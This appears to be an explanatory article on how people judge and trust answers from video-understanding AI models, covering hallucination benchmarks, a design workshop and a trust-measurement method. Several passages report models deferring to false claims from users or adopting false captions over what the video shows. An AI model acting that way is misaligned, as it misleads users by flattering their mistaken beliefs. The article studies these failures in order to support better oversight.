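# Do people notice when a video-understanding AI is wrong, and how does the interface affect their trust?

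## What a user judges when a model answers a question about a video

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In video question answering, a person gives a VLM a clip and asks about what happens in it. The answer is sometimes wrong, and the person can often find this out by replaying the clip. For video, researchers have only begun to study whether people do replay it, how often they catch the errors and what on the screen changes their minds.

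*EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about whether a person in a recording first opened a black-covered notebook or turned on a table lamp. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-32B, a VLM that anyone can download, four still frames from the recording. The early frames show the notebook closed and the lamp off, the late ones show the notebook open and the lamp on, and no frame falls in between. The model could reply with a letter for either action or the word "unclear", which was the correct answer for these four frames. It answered that the lamp came on first, but two further frames from the gap show that the person opened the notebook first. An ordinary product would give the model's answer as a sentence, such as "The person turned on the lamp before opening the notebook", with nothing to mark it as a guess. A user with the recording could replay it and see the mistake,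 probably in well under a minute, since the first and last frames are a median of 17 seconds apart across the whole test.

### How a video becomes an answer

A VLM receives much less of the video than its user does. First, software picks a limited number of frames. If it picks a few dozen from a recording of several minutes, the frames are seconds apart, so a brief action may appear in one frame or none, though its result (a lit lamp) often stays visible. Second, a vision encoder turns each frame into visual features, which are lists of numbers that represent what is in the picture. Models typically extract these features frame by frame and then combine them, according to Chiatti, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping User Trust in Vision Language Models*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, merges every two consecutive frames into a unit and tends to rely on the first meaningful unit and the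 last, according to *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026). Third, a language model uses the features and the question to write the answer, a word or part of a word at a time.

That language model also draws on what it learned in training about how scenes usually go, and no step in this basic chain checks the finished answer against the clip. Researchers call the resulting errors hallucinations, meaning fluent, plausible text that contradicts what the video shows. *SEASON* (2025) separates spatial hallucinations, where the answer mentions objects or attributes that no frame contains, from temporal ones, where it gets the order or causes of events wrong. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies hallucinations by whether the video contains visible evidence that the model misread. For example,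 a model that reports a person standing up has distorted a real event if the clip shows the person sitting down, but has made one up if the clip shows no such movement at all.

Video models can get the order of events wrong because of how they process frames. Many use encoders built for still images and then pool the features across frames, which Huang and colleagues argue tends to discard the motion cues that indicate order and direction. Sparse sampling makes the problem worse, as the lamp example shows.

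Invented content comes more from habit. In one test that Huang and colleagues describe, a model may report that a watermelon burst when a shot hit it, although the melon in the computer-generated clip stays whole. Sound can have the same effect, with music leading a model to report dancing that nobody does. *NOAH* (2025), which inserted foreign clips into videos, found that models leaned harder on the expected story when they received fewer frames, inventing events that fitted or leaving out events that did not. (One of its models left events out at a high rate however many frames it got.)

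The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. *CounterVid* (2026) describes a benchmark in which some questions about ordinary clips are worded to elicit a false account. But wording doesn't explain the lamp error. When Feng and colleagues withheld the images and gave fifteen open model configurations only the descriptions of the two actions, the answers matched the true order about half the time, the rate expected by chance. A partial view led most open models to answer, and they usually committed to an order once the frames showed at least one of the two actions.

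How often current models do this varies widely. Feng and colleagues told every model to answer "unclear" unless the images established the order. When the images left the order open, ten of the twelve open configurations that ran without step-by-step reasoning followed that instruction less than half the time. The best open configuration, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched on, did so 83 percent of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did so 91 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol both did so 97 percent of the time. The researchers chose the frames to create gaps and did not measure how often ordinary sampling leaves them, so these figures are not error rates for a product.

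Contradicting a video model to see whether it holds firm is a poor way for a user to test a doubtful answer about the order of events. *Caved or Convinced* (2026) found that how readily a model accepts a false claim or rejects a true one depends on whether both events appear in the frames it received. If either event is missing, arguing with the model cannot recover it, but the user can replay the clip to see it.

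### Trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is how reliable the model is on the task. Trust is the user's belief about how reliable it is. Reliance is what the user does, which here means accepting or rejecting the model's answer. A user who accepts the wrong answer about the lamp over-relies on the model, and one who rejects a right answer under-relies on it. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not.

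Mehrotra (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of appropriate trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) collects several similar definitions. Some require perceived performance to match actual performance, and others require trust to match trustworthiness. The distinction between trust and reliance matters more in practice, since either can occur without the other. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust", in which a person goes along with a system despite having little or no trust in it. A reviewer with forty clips left and ten minutes to go might well do that. Researchers therefore can't infer from a high score on a trust questionnaire that people accepted the answers, or from acceptance that people believed them.

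Video makes it harder for users to calibrate their trust because a model's accuracy can depend on which frames it received, and users cannot know that unless the interface shows them. Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly 89 percent of the time when the frames established the order of events, but only 33 percent of the time when they did not and the correct answer was "unclear". Both cases can involve the same clip and question, so a user who judges the model by its past answers about order would combine two very different levels of reliability into one impression.

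### Trust as a choice to delegate

Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, propose a definition that a study can apply round by round. They treat trust as it relates to a person's decision to do a task themselves or hand it to the system. Over 15 rounds, each of their 160 participants looked at photographs of dishes from around the world and picked the most likely calorie count from four options. In each round, an AI assistant then made its own pick and explained it. Participants ticked a box if they believed the assistant could estimate better than they could, then chose whose answer to submit.

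Each round yields three facts: whether the participant or the assistant did better, which of them the participant believed did better, and which the participant chose. The researchers counted the answer closer to the truth as better. If the right answer is 97 calories, a person who answers 66 does better than an assistant that answers 143. Ignoring ties, the three facts can combine in eight ways.

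| Who is actually better | Whom the user believes better | Who gets the task | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | System | System | Appropriate trust |
| User | User | User | Appropriate trust |
| User | System | System | Over-trust |
| System | User | User | Under-trust |
| User | System | User | Inconsistent, good outcome |
| System | User | System | Inconsistent, good outcome |
| System | System | User | Inconsistent, bad outcome |
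| User | User | System | Inconsistent, bad outcome |

The inconsistent rows are unusual and cover people who act against their own estimate. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a driver who believes an automatic gearbox shifts well but still shifts by hand for pleasure. People also do the reverse and hand a task to a system they doubt, to escape responsibility for the result.

Between 28 and 41 percent of rounds fell into the inconsistent categories, where belief and choice did not match, depending on the kind of explanation the assistant gave. Over-trust and under-trust together accounted for 17 to 22 percent. The scoring may have inflated the inconsistent share. An empty tick box counted as a belief that the participant was better than the assistant, so participants who thought the two about equal, or who skipped the box, were classed as inconsistent if they submitted the assistant's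 answer. Ties also added to the share, because when the person and the assistant did equally well, any mismatch between belief and choice counted as inconsistency with a good outcome. Even with a generous allowance for these effects, the results suggest that what people accept is not a reliable guide to what they believe.

*Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) adopts this account for VLMs and names two simplifications in it. The account assumes that either the person or the machine does each task alone. It also classes trust only as appropriate or not, so a further measure, such as a scale from 0 to 100, is needed to show how far off it is.

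The first simplification is the most serious one for video because it leaves out checking. A user who reads the model's answer, jumps to the moment in question and then accepts or corrects the answer has neither delegated the task nor done it alone, and the table has no row for this. The account also leaves out effort. A person who watches the whole clip carefully will often be more reliable than the model on a simple question about it. In that case, following the table would mean always doing the task oneself, but people usually ask a model to avoid watching the whole clip.

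The measures also differ in what they count as a mistake. In the calorie study, a participant could submit a wrong answer from the assistant and still show appropriate trust if their own guess was further off. If over-reliance is defined as accepting a wrong answer, the same participant would have over-relied. Judging answers by how close they are makes sense for calories, but it makes little sense for the lamp and the notebook, where one of the two orders is false.

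### What replaying the clip can settle

Participants in *Believing without Seeing* (2025) had to judge whether a VLM's answer was accurate without viewing its visual context, as blind and low-vision users often must. People in that position have only the answer and whatever comes with it. Someone who has the clip can check the answer against it, just as a reader can check a summary against the original document. But a reader can skim the document or search it for a word, while a video takes time to play and the viewer first has to find the relevant moment.

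How much of a video a user must watch to check an answer depends on the claim. The user can confirm that somebody opened the cabinet from a single moment, but has to watch the entire recording to confirm that nobody opened it or that somebody opened it exactly three times. Checking the order of two events requires finding both. Some questions can't be settled by watching, because the action happened off camera or the question is about what the person will do next. These differences are almost unnoticeable with a 17-second clip but become noticeable with an hour of footage.

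Replaying a clip shows whether the answer agrees with it, which is usually what the user wants to know, but not whether the model had grounds for the answer. Feng and colleagues found that when models committed to an order that the frames did not establish, their guesses were better than chance. Among answers that stayed with the same action when the researchers swapped the answer letters, between 58 and 84 percent were right, depending on the model. A user who replays those clips will mostly find that the model was right, and may come to trust it on questions where it was guessing.

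### How rarely researchers have studied users

The evidence so far on hallucination concerns models working with video, while the evidence on delegation comes from people's responses to photographs of food. The same split between studies of models on video and studies of people appears throughout the literature. For their 2025 survey of user trust in VLMs, Chiatti and colleagues searched the previous year's work, found 157 candidate papers and kept 43. Most of the methods in these papers aim to reduce hallucinations or defend models against attacks. Few involve users directly, and where a study needs human judgement, researchers often use another large model instead, presumably because user studies are expensive, slow to organise and raise ethical questions.

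The survey names two exceptions, a study by Fan and colleagues in which people created images with a model, and the calorie study by Mehrotra and colleagues. Neither used video. The calorie study is also a weaker exception than the survey suggests, because the researchers ran their assistant on a commercial food-image classifier and wrote the explanations themselves, so participants never judged text that a VLM had produced. The survey's search was limited to one year, so it will have missed earlier work, and studies have appeared since. Chiatti and her co-authors responded to the gap by presenting a video model to eight prospective users in a workshop, where they also asked which interface features the users considered important.

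## Asking prospective users which interface features matter

Chiatti and colleagues held their workshop in December 2024 at the CODE University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, where one of the researchers works. The participants were five students of software engineering and digital design, two design professors, and a researcher in participatory design. Their familiarity with chatbots varied, but none had significant experience with VLMs. The researchers wanted to learn how trust develops when people first work with a video model, and which features to include in a web app they were planning for larger trust studies. Participants played a game with two AI models and then judged mock-ups of the app.

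The session opened with a 20-minute seminar on what VLMs are and why trust in them needs assessing before anyone builds them into robots. In the scenario, participants had to find out whether the models could help robots learn from videos of people. Everyone therefore knew the topic was trust, which may have made them look harder for mistakes than ordinary users would.

### The game

The participants formed four teams of two, and one partner in each team wore a blindfold. The other watched a short clip, read a written description of it aloud and asked a question about it. After comparing the blindfolded partner's reply with the correct answer, the sighted partner gave the same description to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received no video. Both partners then gave the clip and the question to Video-LLaMA 7B, a small video model with a public web demo, and tried again with the description added. They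 kept the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, at its minimum. After a first attempt they could reword their prompts, and they wrote their observations on a shared online whiteboard.

The clips came from STAR, a benchmark of questions about videos of everyday activities. Each task had three video segments with one question each. Interaction questions are about what a person does with an object, temporal questions are mostly about the order of events, and predictive questions are about what the person will do next. For predictive questions, the clip shows only the first quarter of the action. The researchers turned STAR's multiple-choice questions into open ones and wrote the descriptions themselves.

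The appendix to the survey by Chiatti and colleagues lists all the questions, which are shortened here. The first round was a trial in which a person drops a bag on a sofa, pours a glass of water from a jar and puts the jar down. The question was which object the person put down first.

| Task | Interaction question | Temporal question | Predictive question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plate and glass | What did the person do with the plate at the end? | What did they open before taking the cup? | What will they do next? |
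| 2. Shoe and fridge | Which object did the person throw? | What did they do after taking the two bottles? | What will they do next with the fridge? |
| 3. Sandwich | What object is the person sitting by? | What did they close after holding the food? | What would they eat after closing the fridge? |
| 4. Backpack and papers | What is the person doing with the table? | Where did they put the paper? | What would they tidy up after putting down the notebook? |

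The descriptions contain much of what a player needs. In the description for the first question, a person lowers a plate towards a table, and the correct answer is that they put it on the table. The thrown object is described only as coming off the person's feet, so a shoe is the obvious guess. GPT-4o could do well on such questions without being able to interpret video. Video-LLaMA's first prompt contained only the clip and the question, so at first it had to extract from the clip what the researchers had already written down for GPT-4o.

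| Question type | Blindfolded players, from the description | GPT-4o, from the description | Video-LLaMA 7B, with the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 91.67% | 100% | 25% |
| Temporal | 83.33% | 75% | 33.33% |
| Predictive | 50% | 50% | 8.33% |
| Overall | 75% | 75% | 29.63% |

The scores for each question type are all multiples of one twelfth, so the researchers probably scored twelve answers of each type, although four teams doing four tasks would have produced sixteen. If there were twelve, each answer is worth more than eight percentage points. GPT-4o beat the blindfolded players by one answer on interaction questions and trailed them by one on temporal questions. Video-LLaMA also did better on temporal questions than on interaction questions by one answer. Chiatti and colleagues suggest that this is because its developers fine-tuned it on frames in order, but a difference of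 one answer may be chance.

Video-LLaMA's reported total of 29.63 percent doesn't match its partial scores of 25, 33.33 and 8.33 percent. With equal weights, those average 22.2 percent, or eight correct answers out of 36. Eight out of 27 would give 29.63 percent, so the researchers may have excluded nine answers from the total, but they don't give the counts. The model did badly by either figure.

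### What the players thought of the answers

Video-LLaMA's failures were easy to notice. It gave one team contradictory answers, that the plate was on the table at the end and that the person was still holding it. In another exchange, it kept repeating a sentence about a person standing in a kitchen with a white door in the background. It often described the clip, sometimes quite accurately, without answering the question. By the end, participants distrusted it enough to suggest dropping it from the game.

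But some of the answers that frustrated them were reasonable. When asked what the person closed after holding the food, Video-LLaMA replied that it could not tell because the video did not show the action. This may have been correct, since the model receives only some of the frames. It also declined to predict what a person would eat. STAR has one recorded outcome for each predictive question, so the scoring presumably counted a refusal as an error, even though nobody can know from the first quarter of an action how the rest will go. The blindfolded players and GPT-4o both guessed and were right half the time.

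Participants found GPT-4o's answers "more believable" than Video-LLaMA's, even when GPT-4o was wrong. They had some reason to believe GPT-4o more, since it was right far more often. Their belief in its wrong answers is the workshop's most useful observation about over-reliance, but GPT-4o was answering from text. The workshop did not test whether someone who has just watched a clip would find a fluent wrong answer about it equally believable.

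The study also did not measure how often people catch errors unaided. The sighted player had seen the clip and had the correct answer, so they could spot an error by comparing that answer with the model's reply. The researchers follow Mehrotra and colleagues in describing trust as a choice to delegate, but their published results include no such choices. A player who called a wrong answer believable might still have rejected it if asked whether to rely on it.

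Video-LLaMA's weakness also limits the findings. Users soon learn to doubt a model that contradicts itself or repeats one sentence over and over. It is harder to know when to doubt a model that is usually right and gives its occasional wrong answers in the same tone. Users of Qwen3-VL-32B would face this problem more often, because it was usually right about the order of events when its frames established that order.

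Participants also complained that the game pushed them to finish tasks when they wanted to refine their prompts and follow up on answers. They thought the verb in a question, such as "throwing" or "putting down", strongly affected how players understood it, and some teams tried synonyms in their prompts. On at least one question, the blindfolded player and GPT-4o both answered wrongly, but their responses mentioned that the description and the question used different names for an object. The first task has a similar mismatch, with "glass" in the description and "cup" in the question. A study that leaves such mismatches in will record some misunderstandings as failures of the model.

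### The first page and the TrustMeter

In the second half of the workshop, participants looked at mock-ups of three pages of the planned app. They ranked each page's features by importance, wrote down their reasons and answered more detailed questions through Mentimeter, a live-polling tool. The app was an evaluation interface for research on trust in a video model, rather than a product that answers questions.

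On the first page, most participants ranked the basic features above the TrustMeter, a control for rating their trust in the model from 0 (distrust) to 100 (complete trust). They wanted to use the model before rating it and found such controls less intuitive, especially for people new to AI. They also suggested replacing continuous sliders with a short row of labelled choices.

Their objection to the timing makes sense, because a trust score from someone who has not yet seen an answer reflects what they expect of AI in general, or of the researchers who invited them. But a study may still need that first score. Without it, a low score at the end could mean either that the person lost trust in the model or that they never trusted it.

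The TrustMeter comes from the calorie study by Mehrotra and colleagues, which introduced it to participants differently. They practised with the meter and completed a trial round in which the assistant was always right. The meter started at 50 and kept its value from one round to the next. At the end of each round, participants saw the correct answer and could move the meter if their trust had changed. The meter fell by an average of 15 points when the assistant gave a wrong answer after a right one, and by about 35 points after two wrong answers in a row.

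Those drops show that people lower the meter once they know about an error, but not that they would have lowered it on their own, since the correct answer was on the screen. An unmoved meter is also ambiguous, because the participant may have reconsidered and kept the same number or may not have bothered to touch it.

Chiatti and colleagues recommend warm-up tasks before the first score and repeated readings throughout a session. Warm-up tasks would address the participants' objection, but whether the model answers correctly during them will influence the first score. Everyone in a study should therefore see the same warm-up answers, and the researchers should report how many were right.

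### Scene graphs on the second page

The second page had one field for the model's text answer and another for a scene graph. A scene graph is a diagram whose nodes are the objects in a scene, such as a person or a table, and their attributes, such as "red". A line between two nodes, called an edge, represents a relation such as "holding" or "on top of". Each edge can also be written as a triple of subject, relation and object.

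Video-LLaMA's contradictory answer about the plate would give these two triples for the final moment of the clip:

- person, holding, plate
- plate, on, table

A reader may miss the contradiction in a paragraph of text, but in a graph both edges connect to the plate, and a user who replays the ending can mark the wrong one. The researchers would then know which part of the answer was wrong. If the user only gave the whole answer a low score, they would know that something was wrong but not what.

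A graph of one moment can't show the order of events. For the first task's temporal question, the app would need to show that the person opened the cabinet before taking the cup, either with a series of graphs or with a time on each edge. STAR provides a graph for every frame, which is one reason the researchers chose it. Those graphs come from the dataset's annotations, but the app would ask the VLM to produce its own. If the VLM misread the clip, its graph may repeat the error in its text, and a user could take the agreement as confirmation. The graph also may not reflect how the VLM reached its answer.

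Participants rated the text and the graph as equally important, and 71 percent preferred both on one page. One of the eight participants probably did not answer, because 71 percent matches five out of seven but no whole number out of eight. If the seven had been a random sample of future users, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 29 to 96 percent. They were not a random sample, and professional interface designers may well be more comfortable with a node diagram than most users.

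They also wanted to drag and zoom the graph, scroll with a sidebar, and see colours showing the type and importance of nodes and edges. They asked for pop-up explanations and for the removal of a divider labelled "Response". None of them had used a graph to decide whether an answer was right. Experiments with highlighted objects and moments are better evidence on whether such marks help.

### Ratings and comments on the third page

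The third page collected the user's verdict. Participants gave the highest ranks to the option to rate the model's text answer and the button for going back to the responses. The TrustMeter seemed more relevant to them here than on the first page. They cared less about rating the graph or writing free-text feedback.

The return button may have ranked high because the answers were on the second page and the ratings on the third, so users had to go back or rate from memory. Putting each rating beside its answer might remove the need for the button, although a designer who follows the ranking would keep it.

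Participants ranked the graph rating low. They did not want to give a whole graph one score, but they did want to comment on individual nodes and edges. If nine of a graph's ten edges are right, it isn't obvious what overall score to give, but a person can immediately point to the wrong edge. The participants' explanations suggest replacing the overall rating with feedback on individual nodes and edges, whereas the ranking alone might have led the researchers to remove graph feedback altogether.

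Participants expected users to fill in a trust score more readily than a text box, and they suggested requiring a written reason only for extreme TrustMeter scores. This would yield explanations of the strongest reactions, but extreme scores would take more work to give than moderate ones. If the app asked for a reason above 90, some users would learn to keep their scores at 90 or below. Asking for reasons after randomly selected scores would avoid this problem.

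Overall, participants found the app moderately intuitive and its tasks easy to understand. They were neutral about using it in future because they saw no benefit outside research, but they thought it could support studies like this one. One participant said it would be easier than copying and pasting between the several tools they had used that day. This counts in the app's favour, but almost any single tool would have the same advantage.

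### How to run a feature ranking

A ranking takes little effort to run, and researchers can avoid most of its common faults in advance. Before ranking features, participants should use a working prototype on tasks like those of the real users, with the model giving some right and some wrong answers. People who have only seen a drawing of a feature rank it as they imagine it. The Berlin participants had played the game, but without the TrustMeter or the graph.

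The list shown to participants should describe what each feature does in one sentence, without saying why it is good. The items should also be similar in scope. "Replay the clip from the relevant moment" and "a clear layout" do not belong on the same list, because almost everyone wants a clear layout and it can't be built as a single feature. Each participant should get the list in a different random order, since items near the top tend to attract attention. Participants can only rank features that are on the list, so it helps to ask them what is missing before they start ranking.

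Participants should rank the features alone before discussing them, especially when students and professors are in the same room, as they were in Berlin. The instructions must also define "important", because the same person could rank the features differently for finishing quickly, catching a wrong answer and giving researchers good data. For a study of trust, catching a wrong answer is usually the most useful meaning, so the question could be "Which of these would most help you notice that an answer is wrong?"

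The results should include every participant's ranks, because averages can hide disagreement. Suppose eight people rank five features, and four put the scene graph first while the other four put it last. Its average rank is 3, the same as a feature that all eight put third. The graph might work well as an optional panel, while the other feature has no strong supporters.

Ranks also do not measure how much more people want one feature than another. People may still want the feature ranked last, and they may prefer the first only slightly to the second. Asking participants which features they would remove settles the first point, and having them rate each feature separately helps with the second. Ranks from different pages are not comparable either, since a feature's rank depends on the other features on its page. If the TrustMeter had ranked fifth on one page and second on another, the other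 features on the second page could have been less popular.

Eight people are enough to find problems with a mock-up and collect ideas, but too few to estimate what share of users want a feature. Small groups are normal for this kind of work. For example, *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design* (Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) reports on three workshops with 13 participants in all, also from design and development. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of their workshop limits how far its findings generalise, and they call for more varied participants.

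### Preference and effect

Even a large and careful ranking would show only which features people want. Researchers can learn whether a feature improves people's judgement only by giving some people an interface with it and others one without it, then comparing how many wrong answers each group rejects and how many right answers it accepts.

*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, reports that participants wanted to know how well the AI performs, which features of the case it relied on, how much data it was trained on and whether outsiders endorse it, so that they could calibrate their trust. One participant, considering an AI that estimates house prices, reasoned that a larger database gives the AI more experience and so makes it more trustworthy. Knowing the size of the database would raise that person's trust in every answer, including the wrong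 ones. It might help someone choose between two systems, but it would not help them decide whether a person in a video clip closed the fridge.

Agreement between workshops is also inconclusive about which features matter. *Un-trusting the Chat*, by von Reeken, Salous and Abdenebaoui, reports a session on chat systems that answer from retrieved documents. There, experts in AI and in human-computer interaction proposed colour-coded source references and relevance indicators without numbers. The Berlin participants similarly asked for colour and for labelled choices instead of sliders. Both groups had professional knowledge of the field, so their agreement may reflect shared design habits as much as how users judge answers.

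In the calorie study, Mehrotra and colleagues gave four groups of 40 people different explanations and measured both how people rated them and how they affected trust. One group's assistant disclosed its uncertainty and explained what its confidence figure meant. That group gave its explanations the highest average helpfulness rating, 6.7 out of 10 against 6.3 for the plainest version, though the difference was too small to be reliable. It also set the TrustMeter higher than the group with the plainest version, most clearly in rounds where the assistant was wrong. But its trust was appropriate in 43 percent of rounds, compared with 42 percent for the other group.

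Another group's assistant described possible bias in its data, for example that no chefs were among the people who had labelled the pictures. Participants rated these explanations at 6.4, about the same as the others, but their trust was appropriate in 55 percent of rounds, the best result of the four versions. That measure has the same scoring problems as the tick box, and this group also over-trusted the assistant slightly more often than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. Still, a designer choosing by helpfulness ratings or the TrustMeter would have passed over this version.

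## Choosing the questions, the wrong answers and their order

To test whether an interface helps people catch errors, researchers have to choose clips, questions about them and answers, some of them wrong. Those choices largely decide the result. People will seem good at catching errors if the model keeps contradicting itself, as Video-LLaMA did in Berlin, and bad at it if the wrong answers concern barely visible details. A designer would learn little about the interface from either result.

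### Questions that only the video can settle

Participants can replay a clip to check answers to questions about perception and the order of events, but not predictions about what happens after the clip ends, so accepting a wrong prediction is not a failure to check. Prediction questions therefore don't belong in an error detection rate (the share of wrong answers that participants reject) unless participants can also watch what happened next. They are better suited to testing whether people accept a confident guess when the clip doesn't show the answer.

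Removing or replacing the video shows whether a question can be answered without it. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested models this way on questions about cooking videos. They kept each question but replaced the video with black frames, an unrelated clip, or the same steps in a different order. Suppose the original shows someone cutting vegetables, boiling water, seasoning and serving, and the reordered version ends with boiling the water. If a model still answers that serving is the last step, it is relying on general knowledge about cooking.

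For the black and unrelated clips, one of the four options was that the video did not settle the question. People shown black frames always chose it. With ten seconds of black frames, GPT-5-nano chose it 56.8 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.3 percent, and the four open models between 14 and 18 percent.

A user study needs the same trial with people. One group sees only the question and the model's answer, and a second group also sees the clip. Suppose the first group rejects 60 percent of the wrong answers and the second rejects 70 percent, while both accept the right answers equally often. Then people caught most of the wrong answers through common sense, and the clip added ten percentage points. Such questions leave little room for an interface to make a difference, though they still have some value because real users have common sense too.

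The wording also has to make clear where the answer should come from. In *VisualTrust*, a test with captions added to videos, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) would ask for the price on the shelf tag, rather than just "the price", if a caption also named a price.

Even people who have the clip miss some errors. Sethuraman and colleagues had five students judge 400 pairs of first-person videos and false claims. The students rejected 97 percent of claims that reversed a state, such as milk going into a bowl when it was coming out, and 96 percent of claims that swapped two events. They rejected only 85 percent when the claim changed an attribute, such as glass to wood, and 80 percent when it named a similar action, such as mincing for slicing. If participants in a later study catch 80 percent of errors about similar actions, they may already be doing as well as people can. A pilot in which people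 answer the questions from the clip without AI would show how much participants could improve.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Researchers can use a model's answers without filtering or editing them. Only this approach directly measures how often people miss that model's mistakes on those questions. But a model that is right nine times out of ten makes about two mistakes in 20 answers, which is too few to compare interfaces without many participants. The result also goes out of date when a new model makes different mistakes.

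Researchers can instead pick the model's real mistakes and real correct answers until they reach the error rate they want. The wording is still the model's own, and two groups can judge the same errors through different interfaces, so the study can show which interface works better for those errors. It can't show how much people would rely on the product, because the product's error rate would be different. The researchers may also have favoured errors that are easy to verify, which are probably easier for participants to notice.

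The choice of questions also shapes what participants expect. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), an experiment on decisions made with AI advice, the researchers wanted to anchor participants to the AI's predictions, so they said the model was 85 percent accurate and chose the training trials to match. Its real accuracy was 70.8 percent on the whole training set and 66.5 percent on the test set. A researcher who picks tidy practice examples for convenience could create the same anchor unintentionally.

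The third option is to write the false answers. For the claims about first-person videos, Sethuraman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a true statement about each clip and then a plausible false version. Zhu and colleagues chose the right answer and the wrong answer meant to mislead people before anyone wrote a caption, then made the true and false captions differ by a single fact. This control lets researchers establish which kinds of falsehood people miss, including kinds that a given model rarely produces. However, such studies measure resistance to well-made falsehoods, and a model's own errors may be clumsier.

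How often a model rejects false claims also depends on which model wrote them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9 percent of the false claims it wrote itself and 83.4 percent of those written by the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sethuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini's subtler edits.

Wherever the wrong answers come from, participants must also judge right ones, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. The claims test in REVEAL has the opposite problem, because it included no true claims to match its false ones. As the paper acknowledges, a low score could mean either that a model defers to the user or that it agrees with almost anything.

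### What video models still get wrong

REVEAL consists of five stress tests, which Sethuraman and colleagues ran on up to 12 models, mostly from 2025. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on most measures. The sizes are for whole tests, but some scores cover only part of a test.

| What the model had to do | Questions in the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
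| Name the camera's movement | 500 | 24.3% | 98% | 16.7% |
| Keep its right answers when each frame shows only strips of the scene | 379 | 11% | 97% | – |
| Reject a false claim from the user | 2,232 | 78.9% | 89.6% | 50% |
| Answer questions about re-cut cooking videos | 1,000 | 69.1% | 94.9% | 25% |
| Notice shuffled frames, cuts and similar disruptions in time | 508 | 30.6% | 97% | – |

The human scores come from the same five students on smaller samples, in one case only 25 items, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap on disruptions in time is far larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3 percent of spatial disruptions, such as an inserted object or a colour shift, but fewer than a third of disruptions in time. Between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the score on spatial disruptions rose from 19.3 to 56.2 percent, but the score on disruptions in time stayed just under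 3 percent.

In one illustration, the researchers play a clip of a burning candle backwards. The candle visibly rebuilds itself, but the model describes it melting as usual. To find where information about the direction of time is lost, they trained simple classifiers to tell forward clips from reversed ones using the internal features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With features from the vision encoder, the classifier was right 73.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Inside the language model, accuracy fell from 66–68 percent in the early layers to 51–53 percent in the late ones. The encoder's features therefore carried evidence of the direction, but little of it remained by the stage where the model forms its answer. Replaying the clip would reveal this kind of error to users, but an interface that shows which frames the model received would not, since nothing is missing from them.

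The error rate also depends on the form of the question. When researchers removed an action from a clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct remaining sequence from four options 70 percent of the time. When it had to summarise the clip in its own words, it avoided inventing the missing action only 38 percent of the time. Products mostly answer in sentences, so a study that takes its error rate from a multiple-choice benchmark may set it too low.

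VisualTrust tests newer models on a more ordinary problem: the text that people often put on short videos may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues built 5,063 cases from 2,811 videos and tested 11 models on each case with no added caption, a true caption and a false caption. Mean accuracy was 90.1 percent without a caption, 98.5 percent with a true one and 51.9 percent with a false one. When the false caption was added, 42.8 percent of the answers that had been right without a caption changed to the answer the caption supported, and 0.6 percent changed to another wrong answer.

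How often false captions misled the models depended on what the captions were about. Captions about whether something happened or succeeded changed 72 percent of right answers, compared with 26 percent for captions about order and timing and 8 percent for captions about the subject of the whole video. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview changed the smallest share of its right answers, 23.4 percent. Seed 2.1 Pro was the most accurate model without captions, at 93.4 percent, but changed 46.8 percent of its right answers. High accuracy without captions is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay accurate when given false captions.

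An "are you sure?" button would do little about this. On 500 of the videos, three models gave the caption's answer 34 to 51 percent of the time, and 27 to 47 percent of the time after reviewing their own responses. The rate fell to between 12 and 15 percent when a separate check looked for conflicting evidence and hid the less credible part before the model answered from scratch.

Unlike with the backwards candle, a person who replays one of these clips sees the same false caption the model was given, and has to notice that the picture contradicts it. VisualTrust tested only models, so it can't show how often people would notice. Its matched captions would suit an experiment with people well.

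None of this shows how often a current model is wrong on ordinary questions. Video-MME is a common benchmark, with clips that run from under two minutes to an hour, according to Epoch AI's *Video-MME*. But *Video-MME-v2* (2026), its successor, describes existing benchmarks as increasingly saturated, with scores that overstate the models' abilities. On the new version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and human experts scored 90.7, according to Machine Heart's *Why the Top Video Model Scores Only 49*. The benchmark scores related questions as a group on a non-linear scale, so 49.4 is not the percentage of questions the model got right. Google has since released newer models.

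The VisualTrust scores without captions are more recent and range from 78.6 to 93.4 percent on multiple-choice questions, some of which come from the original Video-MME. Zhu and colleagues chose facts that the clips plainly show, which makes high scores more likely. A researcher planning a study might expect a strong model to get about one in ten such questions wrong, and more if the questions are harder or the answers are free text.

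### What an error rate teaches in 20 trials

Suppose a user judges 20 answers and learns after each whether it was right.

| Model's error rate | Wrong answers in 20 | Correct verdicts from accepting everything | Correct verdicts from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 14 |

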